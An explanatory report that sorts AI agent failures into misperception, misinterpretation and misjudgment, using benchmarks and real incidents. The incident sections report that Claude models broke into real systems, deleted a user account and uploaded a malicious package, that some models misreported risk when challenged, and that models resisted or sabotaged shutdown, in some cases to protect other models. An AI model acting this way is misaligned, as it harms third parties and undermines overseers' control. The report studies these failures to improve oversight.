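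"Grounding error" may also cover more than a failure to see. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 16% of the screen questions correctly with extended reasoning off and 47% with reasoning set to high. The images were the same, so without extended reasoning the model must have left much of the available information unused. The lower score is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the near-miss options misled the model. The error labels apply to a different model, Gemini, but the result is a reason not to treat all 78% as cases where Gemini failed to take in the facts.

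Gupta and colleagues checked their questions against an interactive benchmark. Across 12 models, the ranking on the spatial-planning questions closely matched the ranking on physical tasks in simulated environments (correlation 0.895). This supports using the questions to rank models on spatial planning, but it doesn't establish that the models fail for the same reasons in both settings. Two tests can rank models identically even if one mostly exposes bad vision and the other bad planning.

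### Embodied agents

In EmbodiedBench, published in February 2025, Yang and colleagues analyzed GPT-4o's failures as an embodied agent and found that perception made up 4% of errors in household planning and 33% in manipulation. The household agent chose from ready-made actions, such as picking up a named object. In manipulation, the model had to specify the position and angle of a robot's gripper, so a small error about an object's position could ruin the grasp. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the contrast is still useful because the same model did both kinds of task.

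When a robot misses an object, the model may have chosen badly or the motors may have moved inaccurately. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HumanCLAW*, designed a test that largely removes the second possibility. A VLM controls a simulated human body, which has to find an object in a house, walk up to it and, in about half of the episodes, sit on it. The same cycle repeats every half second:

1. The VLM receives the view from the body's camera and a written history. It describes what it sees and chooses one basic skill with an amount, such as turning by a certain angle or sitting at a certain height.
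2. A checker with a shorter prompt looks for problems, such as an obstacle in the way, and can replace the skill.
3. A separate model, trained on recordings of human movement, turns the skill into half a second of full-body motion.
4. A simulator carries out the motion. The body can't lose its balance, but walls stop it, gravity acts on it and it can knock objects over.

Li and colleagues also measured how accurately the body followed commands. On average, it walked 97% of the commanded distance and turned through 99% of the commanded angle. On stairs, it achieved only 74% to 79% of the commanded step. Poor motor control is therefore unlikely to be the cause when the body walks past a sofa on a level floor.

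Even the best of the nine VLMs, Gemini 3.1, found the target in only 64.9% of the 1,218 episodes and reached it in 42.4%. It completed the whole task in 16.8% of the 597 episodes that required sitting.

Each score requires the model to meet an objective criterion and acknowledge that it has done so. The target counts as found when it covers at least 100 pixels of a 512-by-512 image and the model reports seeing it. It counts as reached when it is within 20 centimetres of the body and the model recognises that it has arrived. Sitting counts when the hips touch the target and the model decides to stop. If the target is in view but the model doesn't mention it, the likely problem is misperception. If the model reports that it has arrived while it is still across the room, it is wrong about where its body is.

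The strongest model reported seeing the target at a rate within 5 percentage points of the rate at which the target was actually visible. It therefore appears to have recognised most targets that came into view, although false sightings may have offset some missed ones. If the gap was similar for whole episodes, the target was visible in at most about 70% of them. In the rest, the agent never faced the target from close enough to see it, so it had failed to look in the right place, much like the phone agents that stopped partway down a list.

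Most of the remaining failures came after the agent had seen the target. Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack "embodied self-awareness", meaning that they fail to track where the body is, whether it has arrived and whether it has hit something. Gemini 3.1's body was colliding with something during 39.5% of its steps. Similarly, *VLAN* found that naming an obstacle correctly made little difference to whether the planned path succeeded.

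Li and colleagues contrast this lack of self-awareness with perception, but the two overlap. Recognising a sofa is easier for a model than perceiving that it is a metre and a half away. In Endsley's terms, a wrong distance can be a Level 1 error, like a missed warning light. A camera at head height may also not show the gap between the hips and the seat, in which case the agent never receives the information it needs.

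One of Li and colleagues' experiments suggests that the camera often supplied enough information. They had added the checker because VLMs' spatial reasoning deteriorated as the history grew, and a model might report reaching an object that was still far away. In 100 episodes with Gemma 4 31B, removing the checker cut the share of targets reached from 27% to 2%. Runs also became much shorter, which is consistent with the agent stopping too soon. If the checker could correct false reports from the current view, that view contained the evidence and the first model had not used it properly. But an agent also needs some history to keep track of its position. With none, it reached only 11% of targets.

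### When a planner removes the other errors

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, found that most of their agent's remaining failures were in perception. The agent's design explains much of this result. A vision-language model first explores a simulated home and records the facts that the task requires, such as that an apple is inside the fridge. A language model then plans from this record, but a formal model of the world permits only actions whose conditions hold, so the plan can't have the agent take the apple out while the fridge is closed. A search procedure compares the permitted plans by their outcomes.

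The agent, run with three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, succeeded on 94.5% to 99.5% of 200 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, and on 90.3% to 97.8% of 134 tasks in ALFWorld. Albinhassan and colleagues traced each failure to the first stage that prevented success. On average, 2.3% of all VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of all ALFWorld tasks failed because the record was incomplete or wrong. For example, the VLM might overlook a fork that blended into a tabletop. In another 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks, the record was usable but the agent still missed the goal.

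These are percentages of tasks, so they look smaller than other studies' percentages of failures. The success rates imply 36 failures across the three models, and about 32 of them (89%) came from errors in acquiring the state.

It would be a mistake to infer that perception is the weak point of household agents in general. Albinhassan and colleagues also gave the largest Qwen model the records from its own exploration and let it plan without the formal model or the search. The VLM had gathered the same facts, so any change in success had to come from planning. The results for ALFWorld were:

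| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Any action allowed | 15.4% | 29.2% |
| Only possible actions allowed | 32.3% | 95.5% |

The faults interact here. Restricting the actions adds about 17 points on its own and search adds about 14, but together they add 80. Neither change tests misjudgment alone, because both correct faulty projection as well as poor choices. The restrictions supply knowledge of what each action requires, and the search works out what the actions lead to.

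The experiment also shows that perception's share of failures can rise a lot simply because the agent gets better at planning, while its perception stays the same. The large model solved 95.5% of the tasks from the records it had, so at most about 5% can have failed because it lacked a usable record. With unrestricted planning and extended written reasoning, it failed about 83% of the tasks, and bad records could account for only about one in twenty of those failures. With the full planner, they could account for nearly all the failures that remained.

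### Why the results conflict

Different mistakes affect the results of whole tasks and single-screen questions. An agent that clicks beside a button during a task may notice and try again, but its first answer to a multiple-choice question is final. During a task, the agent can also lose track of its progress, which can't happen in a single question. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the Claude Opus 4.7 agent succeeded on 58.9% of tasks that people could do in five steps or fewer, but on only 28.2% of those that took people eleven or more.

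Agents also receive the screen in different forms. In *EgoUseBench*, they get a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text description of the elements on the page, and act on an element by giving its number. The Claude, GPT and Gemini agents in the phone study could likewise refer to marks laid over the screen. An agent that selects an element by number may choose the wrong one, but it can't click slightly off target. Many of the screen questions from Gupta and colleagues require precision to within a few pixels.

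The distribution of failure types can depend on which models are tested. *EgoUseBench* also tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised for operating screens, and all 598 of that model's labelled failures were state-control errors. Adding its runs and those of two other models raises state control from 7% to 51% of labelled failures and lowers perception from 11% to under 6%.

But a stronger model does not necessarily have a smaller share of perception errors. In the two video versions, perception accounted for 11% of Terra's labelled failures and 10% of Kimi's, although Terra had only 4 known perception errors in 400 runs, compared with 20 for Kimi. The shares were similar because Terra had fewer errors of nearly every kind.

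Models often disagreed with human annotators in *CUADebug*, so labels from the two aren't interchangeable. Gupta and colleagues had the tested model label its own errors, and people checked 100 of the labels across all five areas. The model also had access to the correct option when it assigned a label. If the right and wrong options were neighbouring points on a screen, it could easily choose "grounding error" even if it had misunderstood the instruction.

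A study's results also depend heavily on how it classifies grounding. Gupta and colleagues count it among the failures that precede planning, whereas *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* groups it with execution. In *CUADebug*, perception accounts for 18% of the failures, but adding the separate category for grounding and interaction would raise that to 30% without any change in the agents' behavior.

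Studies use different rules to choose among the errors in a run. Suppose an agent clicks just beside a button, sees no change and repeats the click twenty times. An investigator who looks for the first error would choose the bad click, while one who labels the most visible problem would choose the repetition. An investigator following the rule in the audit of benchmark scores could also choose the repetition, because one bad click is easy to correct and might not have made the run fail. Gupta and colleagues instead asked for the single label that best fit each wrong answer.

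### Which comparisons are legitimate

The main 2026 results measure quite different things:

| Study | Agent | Sample | Labeller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | Various web and desktop agents | 122 genuine failures | Two models, with human review of most runs | Checking and feedback 39%, planning 35%, execution and grounding 14% of failures |
| Feng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,287 steps in 62 failed runs | People | Misreadings in 0.08% of steps |
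| *EgoUseBench* | Terra, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen | 604 labelled failures out of 807 | GPT-6 Luna, with a person for uncertain cases | Linking 49%, intent 32%, perception 11%, state control 7%, verification 1% of labelled failures |
| Gupta and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A sample of wrong answers about screens | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with some human checks | Grounding 78% of wrong answers |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.1, the best of nine | 1,218 episodes, 597 with sitting | Simulator measurements and the model's own statements | Success rates: found 65%, reached 42%, sat down 17% |
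| Albinhassan and colleagues | Qwen3.5 in three sizes, with a formal planner | About 36 failures in 1,002 runs | The researchers | Acquiring the state about 89% of failures |

The safest comparisons are within a single study that changes one thing at a time. The experiment with and without the formal planner is the best, because the agent starts from the same facts each time. The three versions in *EgoUseBench* also share their tasks, websites and goals, so the difference in success between written requirements and video is meaningful. The difference in labelled perception errors is less meaningful, because one version had no video to misperceive.

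*CUADebug* and the audit of benchmark scores are the most closely matched studies. Both trace failures in full runs to one early mistake, and both include OSWorld tasks. Wrong coordinates or elements caused 10% of the failures in the first and 7% in the second, which are reasonably close given the small samples. Their planning shares, 54% and 35%, are harder to compare because *CUADebug* puts misjudged progress under reasoning and control, while the audit would count some of it as a failure to check.

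The misreading rate of 0.08% is a share of the steps in which capable agents read values in a shopping app, while the grounding rate of 78% is a share of wrong answers to questions that researchers had selected for difficulty, so the two are compatible. To compare them directly, someone would have to take screens from failed runs and ask the same model to locate the elements it had needed.

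## Real incidents: false belief or bad choice

When an agent does harm outside a test, investigators usually have one incident and an incomplete record, rather than hundreds of runs to compare. People often argue publicly about whether the agent acted on a false belief about its situation or understood the situation and made a bad choice. The first points to misperception or misinterpretation, and the second to misjudgment.

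One way to tell a false belief from a bad choice is to ask whether the agent would have acted differently with a correct belief. If so, the false belief explains the action. Otherwise, the fault lies in the choice. Explaining what "last year" meant would have corrected the bookkeeper's agent in the misinterpretation run, but in the misjudgment run the agent had no false belief to correct.

If investigators can replay an incident, they can run this corrected-belief test as an experiment. Otherwise they have to infer the answer from the record, for instance from what the agent did when its belief was right.

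### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running self-driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. Its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. Both sensors detected her before she became visible in the car's forward video, which was only about two seconds before the impact.

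| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Continues |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continues |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | Continues |
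| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continues |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continues |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Detects an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and the usual goal assigned to that type of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. An unknown object had no assigned goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions. It could have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

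Mistaking a person for a vehicle is a misperception, like mistaking one bag of fluid for another in a hospital. The more important error was the wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, which is a misinterpretation at Level 3. The car had measured a series of her positions that led across the road and into its lane. It did not need to classify her as a pedestrian to avoid her, since it should also have avoided a crossing bicycle or an unknown object.

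The car failed in a different way in the last 1.2 seconds. By then the software correctly predicted a collision, but Uber had programmed it to hold off for one second whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking (more than 7 metres per second squared) or a very abrupt change in braking. The engineers worried about false alarms and relied on the human operator to take over in a real emergency, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to reduce the force of the impact.

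So the corrected-belief test gives different answers for different moments. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. The newer software differed in several ways, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of the prediction, but some arithmetic helps. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and the newer software recognised her at a distance of 88 metres. The steady deceleration needed to stop in that distance is

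$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 88} \approx 2.3 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

That is about a third of the old software's limit, so a correct prediction at that point would very likely have prevented the crash, even with the old braking rules. In the last 1.2 seconds, by contrast, the car's belief was correct, but it still did not brake hard because of a bad choice the engineers had made in advance.

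The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than either fault. The operator was streaming a video on a phone throughout the trip and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB could not determine whether the pedestrian had made an error of perception, such as misjudging the car's speed, or an error of judgment in assuming that it would brake. The car had recorded how its software classified her at every stage, but there was no comparable record of what she thought about the car.

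### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found "recurrent incursions" into construction zones, which earlier fixes had not stopped. The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Kelety (2026) also reports that phrase in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

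The regulator and the company disagreed about how serious and frequent the problem was, which leaves open why the cars entered the construction zones. The regulator wants proof that the cars can reliably both detect these zones and respond to them, so it has not committed to one explanation.

Waymo had addressed the cause more directly in a recall filing earlier in the year, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It attributed such incursions to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A car that recognises a lane is closed but enters it anyway to keep away from a truck has made a choice, perhaps a bad one, whereas a car that doesn't recognise the closure has a false belief.

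The earlier events seem to involve different kinds of error. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the filing on six events in April in which the cars did not recognise closures and drove past them. Quartz (2026) reports that in May seven cars bypassed traffic cones and drove through lanes where construction was under way. A car that steers around a cone has evidently detected it, but it may have treated the cone as an obstacle and missed that a row of cones closes the lane, which would be misinterpretation. The car on Interstate 280 may likewise have detected the patrol cars and taken them for slow traffic.

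Another Waymo recall comes closer to a failure of response alone. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. But a car might still have underestimated the depth of the water.

Waymo could investigate the cause of the November events by replaying its recordings in a simulator with the lanes marked as closed. If the cars then stayed out, the original problem was that they hadn't recognized the closure. If they still entered, the problem was how they prioritized it. The public accounts don't include results from such a test, so the cause is still unknown.

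### Files moved to a folder that did not exist

In July 2025, a product manager asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. According to the user's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. It then ran a command to move each file into the missing folder. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can instead rename the file to the folder's name. Each file therefore overwrote the one before, until only the last was left.

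The corrected-belief test clearly points to a false belief here, although nobody ran it as an experiment. An agent that knew the folder was missing would have had no reason to move anything there. It would have tried again to create the folder, because losing the files didn't help complete the task. The agent also seems to have mispredicted what the move command would do, but that mistake would not have mattered if the folder had existed.

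It is less clear how the false belief arose. If the error message never reached the model, or the model overlooked it, the failure was a misperception. If the model read the message and took it for a sign of success, the failure was a misinterpretation. The exact output the model received would settle this. The agent later accused itself of gross incompetence in an apology, but it wrote that after the loss and may have had little insight into the cause, so the apology can't settle the question.

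The agent could also have listed the new folder's contents before moving the first file. Its false belief explains the loss, but skipping such an easy check was also a failure.

### Claude models that reached real systems

The incidents Anthropic investigated in 2026 are much better documented. During security exercises, several Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's computers. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and they broke into real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

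To separate belief from choice, the company replayed parts of the transcripts with edited evidence. These are the main results for the three models it studied in depth:

| Model | Belief during the incident | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Stronger signs that it was real | About 45% still took the next step towards the attack, as before |
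| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet | None continued by the original route |
| Internal research model | The internet was simulated | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | The share that stopped rose from 5.5% to 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | A record showing a long-established business | 67% still engaged the target, compared with 69% before |
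| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% engaged it, mostly just reading |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | A note from the operator prohibiting access | None engaged it |

The Opus 4.7 incident shows why an investigator has to correct the right belief. The model had found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted a user account. It already knew that the company was real, so more evidence of that made no difference. But it also believed that it had permission, and clear signs that it did not have permission stopped most of the attacks. An investigator who had corrected only the first belief would have concluded that the model was willing to attack anyone. The banner is better evidence that the belief about permission mattered than the operator's note is, because the note is also a direct order,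 which could stop a model whatever it believed.

The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) investigating whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but it rarely stopped in replays. When the researchers wrote a correction of its belief into its reasoning, the share that stopped rose to 100%. That somewhat overstates the effect of the correction, because even a neutral insertion raised the share to 14%. But when they replayed the investigation with only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked those targets. Misinterpretation is the best label for this case, although the model then looked for other targets that might be simulated.

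Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. At one point in the replays, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs, which rose to 88% when it saw stronger signs that its surroundings were real, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when it was certain the target was real, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

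If a belief had to be either true or false, the test would classify this as a false belief, because the model stopped when it knew the truth. But an agent can also think that something is possibly true. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is real, $H$ the harm if it is, and $B$ the benefit of going ahead if it is not. Going ahead is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p)B > pH, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

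If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, the agent should stop once the probability of harm, $p$, reaches 1%. When an investigator interrupted a replay to ask for this probability, Mythos 5 put it at 5%. When the investigator asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% or less, although it had received no new information. When challenged like this in cases where it had acknowledged some chance of real harm, it retracted the acknowledgment 56% of the time and stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time.

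Mythos 5 was wrong about its situation, but it also took risks that were unjustified even by its own estimate of the odds. It therefore had a false belief and made a bad choice. The bad choice is more serious, because a developer could correct the belief by telling the model the truth, but can't expect to do that in every situation where the model is unsure.

Part of the model's apparent bias could be reasonable trust in its operators. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions. But the copies did not have the earlier context, which included the instruction that there was no internet access, and any agent should give some weight to what its operators tell it. Trust is a weaker explanation for the model's answers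 about harm, since it admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when told that its answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise. Readings of the model's internal activity also suggested unspoken doubts, but Anthropic considered those results inconclusive.

Simulated versions of the incident can't show whether a false belief or a bad choice caused it. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 simulated runs, always after deciding that something about the situation was fake. Because it was right, the runs can't show what it would have done if it had correctly believed its target was real.

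### Models that interfered with a shutdown

In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a set of maths problems. People argued over whether the models were protecting themselves or had received conflicting instructions.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes an attempt to find out. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem came a notice that the next request would shut the machine down. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately. They ran 1,000 episodes under each of these conditions:

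| Condition | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing a shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Told to shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of episodes, but saving its work or looking at a file also counted as not complying, so it did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93%. The last three conditions had no failures in 1,000 episodes, so the true failure rate there is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 episodes with the clarified instructions.

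These results are good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in this setting. A model with such a drive should have resisted most when it faced being wiped, and finishing some maths should not have made it willing to shut down. The researchers attribute the original behavior to ambiguity about which instruction mattered more. In this report's terms, that would be misinterpretation, because the models had a false belief about what the user wanted.

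But the clarified instruction was an order as well as an explanation, so it could have corrected a model that misunderstood the user or overruled one that understood and preferred to finish the problems. One commenter on the post objected along these lines, arguing that the model saw that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal and complied only because the instruction was so explicit. Developers can't write an explicit instruction for every such conflict. Another commenter replied that avoiding a shutdown to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the first was enough to explain the results.

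The reply answers the charge of self-preservation, but it doesn't rule out misjudgment. A model that knowingly puts its task ahead of a request to shut down has chosen badly even if it doesn't care about its own survival.

Palisade's instructions were already fairly clear. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* includes a prompt telling models that they must allow a shutdown even if their task is unfinished, and that this takes priority over "literally any other instruction". OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted. Google DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its own, and took this as further evidence that behavior depends heavily on wording. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covering more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, also reports that wording mattered. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less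 often when it was in the system prompt.

Grok 4's behavior is the strongest evidence that ambiguous instructions do not explain shutdown resistance in general. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter instructions raised its rate of resistance from 93% to 97%. If the model had misunderstood the user's priorities, those instructions should have reduced its resistance. It might instead have believed that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle. Gemini considered that possibility in 89% of the episodes where it received the advance instruction but did not comply. To test this explanation, researchers would have to convince a model that the shutdown was real, which is hard in an artificial environment.

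The dispute continued in 2026, when Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* reported that a Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. But Song, whose team had seen models protect other models from being shut down, told Fortune that the team's prompts did not stress the goal's importance. Such emphasis therefore can't explain the team's results, although the models might still have misunderstood what their users wanted.

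The likely explanation therefore depends on the model. Gemini could plausibly have misinterpreted the instructions, which would explain its behavior without self-preservation. For Grok 4, a bad choice is harder to rule out.

### Beliefs the agent had reason to doubt

The corrected-belief test can make it too easy to excuse an agent. The operator in Tempe would surely have braked if aware of the pedestrian, so by this test the failure to brake came from a missing fact. But the operator was unaware of the pedestrian because they had decided to watch a video.

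Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. In a 1983 paper with that title, Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. The doctor doesn't know about the danger, but would have learned of it by reading a medical journal. Smith separates the earlier failure to learn of the danger from the later harmful act. An investigator can do the same by applying the test once to the harmful action and once to the moment when the agent could have checked.

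Opus 4.7's harmful action was based on a false belief about permission. When investigators asked who had authorised access to a real company's system, it answered every time that nobody had. It already had the information it needed to doubt its belief, yet it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays. Skipping that check before deleting someone's account was a misjudgment. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real after it reached the internet, and Anthropic calls its assessment of the situation "negligent". That word fits the internal research model less well, because that model investigated at length before reaching the wrong conclusion.

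An agent that stopped to verify every belief would be useless. Failing to check is a misjudgment when the agent had a specific reason for doubt, a check was easy and a mistake could do serious harm. The first condition is hard to apply in hindsight, because a belief looks doubtful once we know it was false. The best evidence is therefore doubt that the agent recorded at the time. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that a protection it had met "smells like the REAL internet", then convinced itself otherwise. The public account of the Gemini CLI agent includes no comparable sign of doubt, so the case that it misjudged depends on whether it received an error message.

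Tracing an error to a failure to check also risks a regress, because the agent may have falsely believed that no check was necessary. Some philosophers, including Gideon Rosen, argue that ignorance is culpable only if it traces back to something the person knowingly did wrong. Few of these agents would be culpable by that standard. Investigators can use a lower one, because they are deciding what to repair, not whom to punish. An agent that neglects obvious checks needs better checking habits, whether or not it realised it was neglecting them.

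The US Model Penal Code makes a similar distinction between recklessness and negligence. A reckless person consciously disregards a serious risk, while a negligent person is unaware of a risk that they should have noticed. Anthropic uses "recklessness" more broadly, to mean a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. By the legal definitions, Opus 4.7 was closer to negligent, and Mythos 5 was reckless in the replay where it noted that a system looked real and wrote "proceeding regardless".

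### The developer's interest in a label

Developers are usually more comfortable diagnosing a false belief than a misjudgment. A false belief suggests that the system's goals were sound and that a better sensor, a clearer prompt or a corrected setting will prevent a repeat, whereas a misjudgment raises doubts about the system's other decisions.

Anthropic first disclosed three of its own incidents on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* quotes the company as calling them a "failure of operational security". In September, Anthropic revised this account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only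 on what Claude had said.

The revised account deserves more weight than the first because it rests on experiments and goes against the company's interest. It also led to a different kind of cause, in the model's training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had been trained to accept that some tasks were impossible. It released the other, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving out that training a mistake. If the company had accepted the first explanation, it might have fixed only the network settings. But some conclusions in the revised account do suit Anthropic, such as the claim that the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

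Other organisations also have an interest in how failures are explained. Google DeepMind was testing its own model when it attributed shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions, and it said the danger came more from accidents than from models pursuing their own aims. Palisade warns about loss of control, so it has some interest in the more alarming explanation. Waymo called its freeway incidents "largely isolated", which makes a narrow repair seem sufficient, while a regulator that has already seen one repair fail has reason to look for a broader fault.

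In Tempe, the NTSB listed Uber's poor management of safety risks among the contributing factors, rather than blaming only the operator, which would have left the software as it was. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object was reclassified, and removed the one-second delay before braking.

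## What each attribution implies for oversight

Uber needed both of its repairs after the Tempe crash, because neither would have corrected the other fault. Failures on a desktop also call for different measures, depending on their kind:

| Failure | Measures that act on it | In the bookkeeper's case |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Better or additional inputs, independent checks of what is on the screen | The agent gets the folder names as text as well as in a screenshot |
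| Misinterpretation | Clarifying questions, stated assumptions, confirmation that an action had its intended effect | The agent asks whether "last year" means 2025 |
| Misjudgment | Training, narrower permissions, approval of irreversible actions | The agent has no permission to delete a folder that has no copy |
| Execution error | Action checks, undo | The program confirms which folder the click selected before it sends the Delete key |

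Attributing a failure to the wrong cause can leave the real fault in place. Suppose the agent read and understood everything correctly but chose to delete the 2026 folder to clear the disk warning. If the bookkeeper assumes that it misread the folder's name and switches to sharper screenshots, the agent's judgment stays the same. The repair may still seem to work, because the disk now has free space and the agent has no warning to clear. When the disk fills up again, the agent may delete something else.

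Treating a misperception as a misjudgment is the opposite mistake, just as useless and probably more expensive. If the agent misread a digit, retraining it to care more about users' files wouldn't stop it from deleting the 2026 folder, because it would still believe that this was the 2025 folder. Retraining might make it ask for permission first, but it would ask to delete Invoices_2025, and the bookkeeper would say yes.

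### Better inputs and independent checks

An agent that misses a fact in a screenshot may be able to get it another way. For example, the operating system stores a folder's name as text, even if the name is illegible in a shrunken image. *Tactile* gives agents the accessibility data that programs provide for screen readers, and falls back on text recognition and the image where that data is poor. With *Tactile*, OpenAI's Codex agent completed 50.0% of desktop tasks, up from 41.1%. The gain was about 10 points in programs with good accessibility data and less than 6 in the others. Some of the gain may have come from more accurate clicking, since the data also includes button locations.

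Accessibility data also has gaps. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examined collections of app screens and found that in the newer one, about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. For input controls, the figure was 73%. These counts include some decorative images that need no description, but an agent relying on the text alone would still miss a lot. The paper recommends using the text and the image together.

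An independent check needs evidence that the agent did not already have. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that judged from one screenshot whether something unexpected had happened, and its judgments predicted failure no better than chance. Asking a second model to look at the same picture is a weak safeguard, because it may misread a blurred digit just as the agent did.

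A check that gathered new evidence did better. Before the agent in that study changed anything, a program inspected files and open windows, ran harmless commands and searched the web to find out whether the task was possible. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. For the bookkeeper's agent, a command that lists the folders would return both names in full, whatever the screenshot's resolution.

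### Questions, assumptions and confirmation

Better inputs don't necessarily fix a misinterpretation. For example, models that could see several cars still answered about only one. The user often has the missing information, so the agent can ask for it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people work with Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that runs a web browser. Six wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions, and two suggested that it ask them all at once. This suggests that people would tolerate questions, but the study did not measure how many errors the questions prevented.

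An agent can't ask about everything, so it also helps if it states what it has assumed. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that it had assumed they lived outside Washington State.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then compared three ways of summarising a finished task for another twelve participants, eight of whom had been in the first study. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to the evidence. The third listed the task's requirements, ticked off if the agent had met them, and the assumptions behind its answer. These are the shares of wrong answers that participants recognised as wrong or unconfirmed:

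| Summary | Wrong answers recognised |
|---|---|
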